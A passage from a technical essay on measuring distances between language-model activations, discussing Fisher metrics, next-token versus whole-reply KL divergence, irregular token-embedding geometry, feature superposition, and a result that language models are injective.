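| From 50% to 51% | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| From 1% to 2% | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.083 |

The two changes are equal by Euclidean distance, but the second is half as large as the first by angle and about four times as large by Fisher length. Cavanagh and colleagues prefer the Fisher metric because it is the only one of the three that matches KL divergence for small changes. That is a good reason if we care about KL divergence, but it doesn't show that the next token is the right output to study.

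For a whole reply, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathrm{average}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big],$$

where the average runs over the beginnings of replies drawn from $P$. A next-token metric includes only the first term. Suppose a chatbot begins its answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Germany?" with "The". The first term is then close to zero, although the answers soon name different cities.

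Changing an activation in some direction can leave the next-token prediction unchanged but still affect later predictions, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. This doesn't apply to the activation after the last layer, which isn't used when processing later tokens. At earlier layers, the next-token metric would give such a change almost no length, so a metric for behaviour should cover later tokens as well. That takes more computation and requires us to decide how much of the reply to include.

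### The same activation in different texts

A VAE's decoder receives only the latent vector, so each latent vector has a single metric. The later layers of a language model also use information from the other tokens in the text, so if the same activation occurred in two texts, it could have a different metric in each.

Suppose a direction in a bank chatbot's activations represents the customer's language. A small step along this direction could change the reply a lot if the bank has told the chatbot to reply in that language, but might do almost nothing if the bank has told it to reply only in English.

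To measure the distance between activations from two different texts, we therefore have to choose which text surrounds the path between them. We can avoid this choice by treating all of a text's activations as one long vector. But then texts with different numbers of tokens lie in spaces of different dimensions, so no path connects them.

### Tokens as separate points

VAE training adds noise to each latent vector before decoding it, so the decoder learns to produce sensible images for nearby vectors too. But a language model's vocabulary is finite, so any path between two tokens' vectors passes through vectors that belong to no token and that the model never received during training.

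The token vectors could still be scattered over some smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this by counting how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the count grows roughly as $r^d$, so doubling $r$ multiplies it by about 4 in two dimensions and 8 in three. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$ should therefore be a straight line with slope $d$. A clear bend in the line means the surface is irregular or very sharply curved near that token.

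The test found significant bends at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of three other models. That is only about one token in a thousand, but passing the test doesn't prove that the surface is smooth around the other tokens. Many of the tokens with bends were word fragments or could appear only at the beginning of a word.

Differences in dimension are a more widespread problem. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) estimated a median dimension of about 16 for GPT-2 tokens that contain digits and about 498 for other tokens. They conclude that the token space is a stratified manifold, a space made of pieces with different dimensions.

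The higher estimates are fragile because they depend on very small differences in distance. On a 498-dimensional surface, a 1% increase in $r$ multiplies the count by about 140, and an increase of little more than 2% would take it from one token to the whole vocabulary. The estimates also depend on scale. In the later study, the median dimension for GPT-2 was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones.

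Robinson, Dey and Chiang warn that geodesic distances between tokens may be unstable and may have nothing to do with meaning. Some tokens also appear to be isolated, so no path along the surface would reach them. These findings apply to the vectors that enter the model, and activations from later layers may be arranged differently. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities can persist into a typical transformer's output, but they didn't measure whether prompts with irregular tokens produce less stable replies.

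### Many features in one distance

An activation usually reflects many features of a text at once, such as its language, topic and grammar. If we write it as a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$, the squared distance between two activations is

$$\Big\|\sum_i \Delta a_i\,v_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i(\Delta a_i)^2\|v_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}\Delta a_i\,\Delta a_j\,v_i^\top v_j,$$

where $\Delta a_i$ is the difference in the strength of feature $i$.

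A large difference in one feature can hide differences in others. Suppose two texts name different weekdays in different languages, and the language difference alone puts their activations 5 apart in a direction perpendicular to the circle of weekdays. If the circle has radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days three apart are 1.95 apart, so the total distances are 5.08 and 5.37. The straight-line distance between the days more than doubles, but the total distance grows by only 6%.

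The second sum in the formula matters when features aren't perpendicular, and they can't all be perpendicular if a model has more features than dimensions. For example, if two features have unit directions with a cosine of 0.3, increasing both by 1 moves the activation a distance of 1.61, while increasing one by 1 and decreasing the other by 1 moves it only 1.18.

Image models have this problem too. Faces differ in many ways besides hair colour and an open mouth, which may be why neither of the distances Shao and colleagues tested separated faces well by those two features. The pullback metric gives more weight to features that affect the output, but it still combines them into one number, so it doesn't solve the problem.

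### Distinct activations can still have the wrong distances

The theorem of Syrota and colleagues requires the decoder to be injective, meaning that it never gives two latent vectors the same output. According to a recent result, language models are injective, but that result concerns a different map.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at their last token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations, then shows that ordinary training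 steps can't move the weights onto the thin set.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. A separate algorithm, which recovers the exact prompt from the activations at all its token positions, recovered every token of 100 test prompts in GPT-2-small.

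This result covers the map from texts to activations, while Syrota and colleagues need the map from latent vectors to outputs to be injective. It also doesn't apply to arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that language models are invertible only on actual inputs. For example, doubling the last activation in a model with RMSNorm has practically no effect on the prediction.

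Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that distances between activations reflect distances in meaning. The map that sends 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.001 and 1,000 is injective, but it makes two equal steps differ by a factor of almost a million. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues even covers untrained models with random weights, which give every prompt a different activation without having learned what any word means. Their result guarantees that the activation contains the information about the prompt, but a researcher who wants to compare meanings still has to find out how the model arranges that information.

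### One concept at a time

Many of these problems become smaller if we study one concept in one task. Oozeer and colleagues describe the days of the week as a one-dimensional circle inside the residual stream. If we ask questions in a fixed format and record only the probabilities of the seven days and "other", the map from the circle to the output goes from one dimension to seven, so it can have full rank, like the decoder of a VAE. Averaging the activations for each answer removes much of the influence of other features, and the task determines which outputs to compare.

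In this setting, Wurgaft and colleagues found their correlation of 0.99 between distances along the weekday activations and distances along the outputs. To avoid inflating it, they left out pairs of points that lay on the same path between two days, because the distance between such points is part of a length that the comparison already includes.

Full rank still isn't guaranteed, because steps have length zero wherever the prediction stays constant along part of the circle. The experiments on stable regions suggest that this can happen. Restoring the rank doesn't necessarily help. Konior and colleagues also tried restricting their encoder to an estimate of the surface on which the data lie, which in theory removes the degeneracy, but their classifier did no better on any dataset.

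Even for weekdays, the points between the average activations for Monday and Tuesday may not correspond to any text, and a different question could change the metric. The distances might also change if the model were retrained. Following Syrota and colleagues' experiment, one could test this directly by training several language models from different random starts and comparing the distances along their weekday curves.
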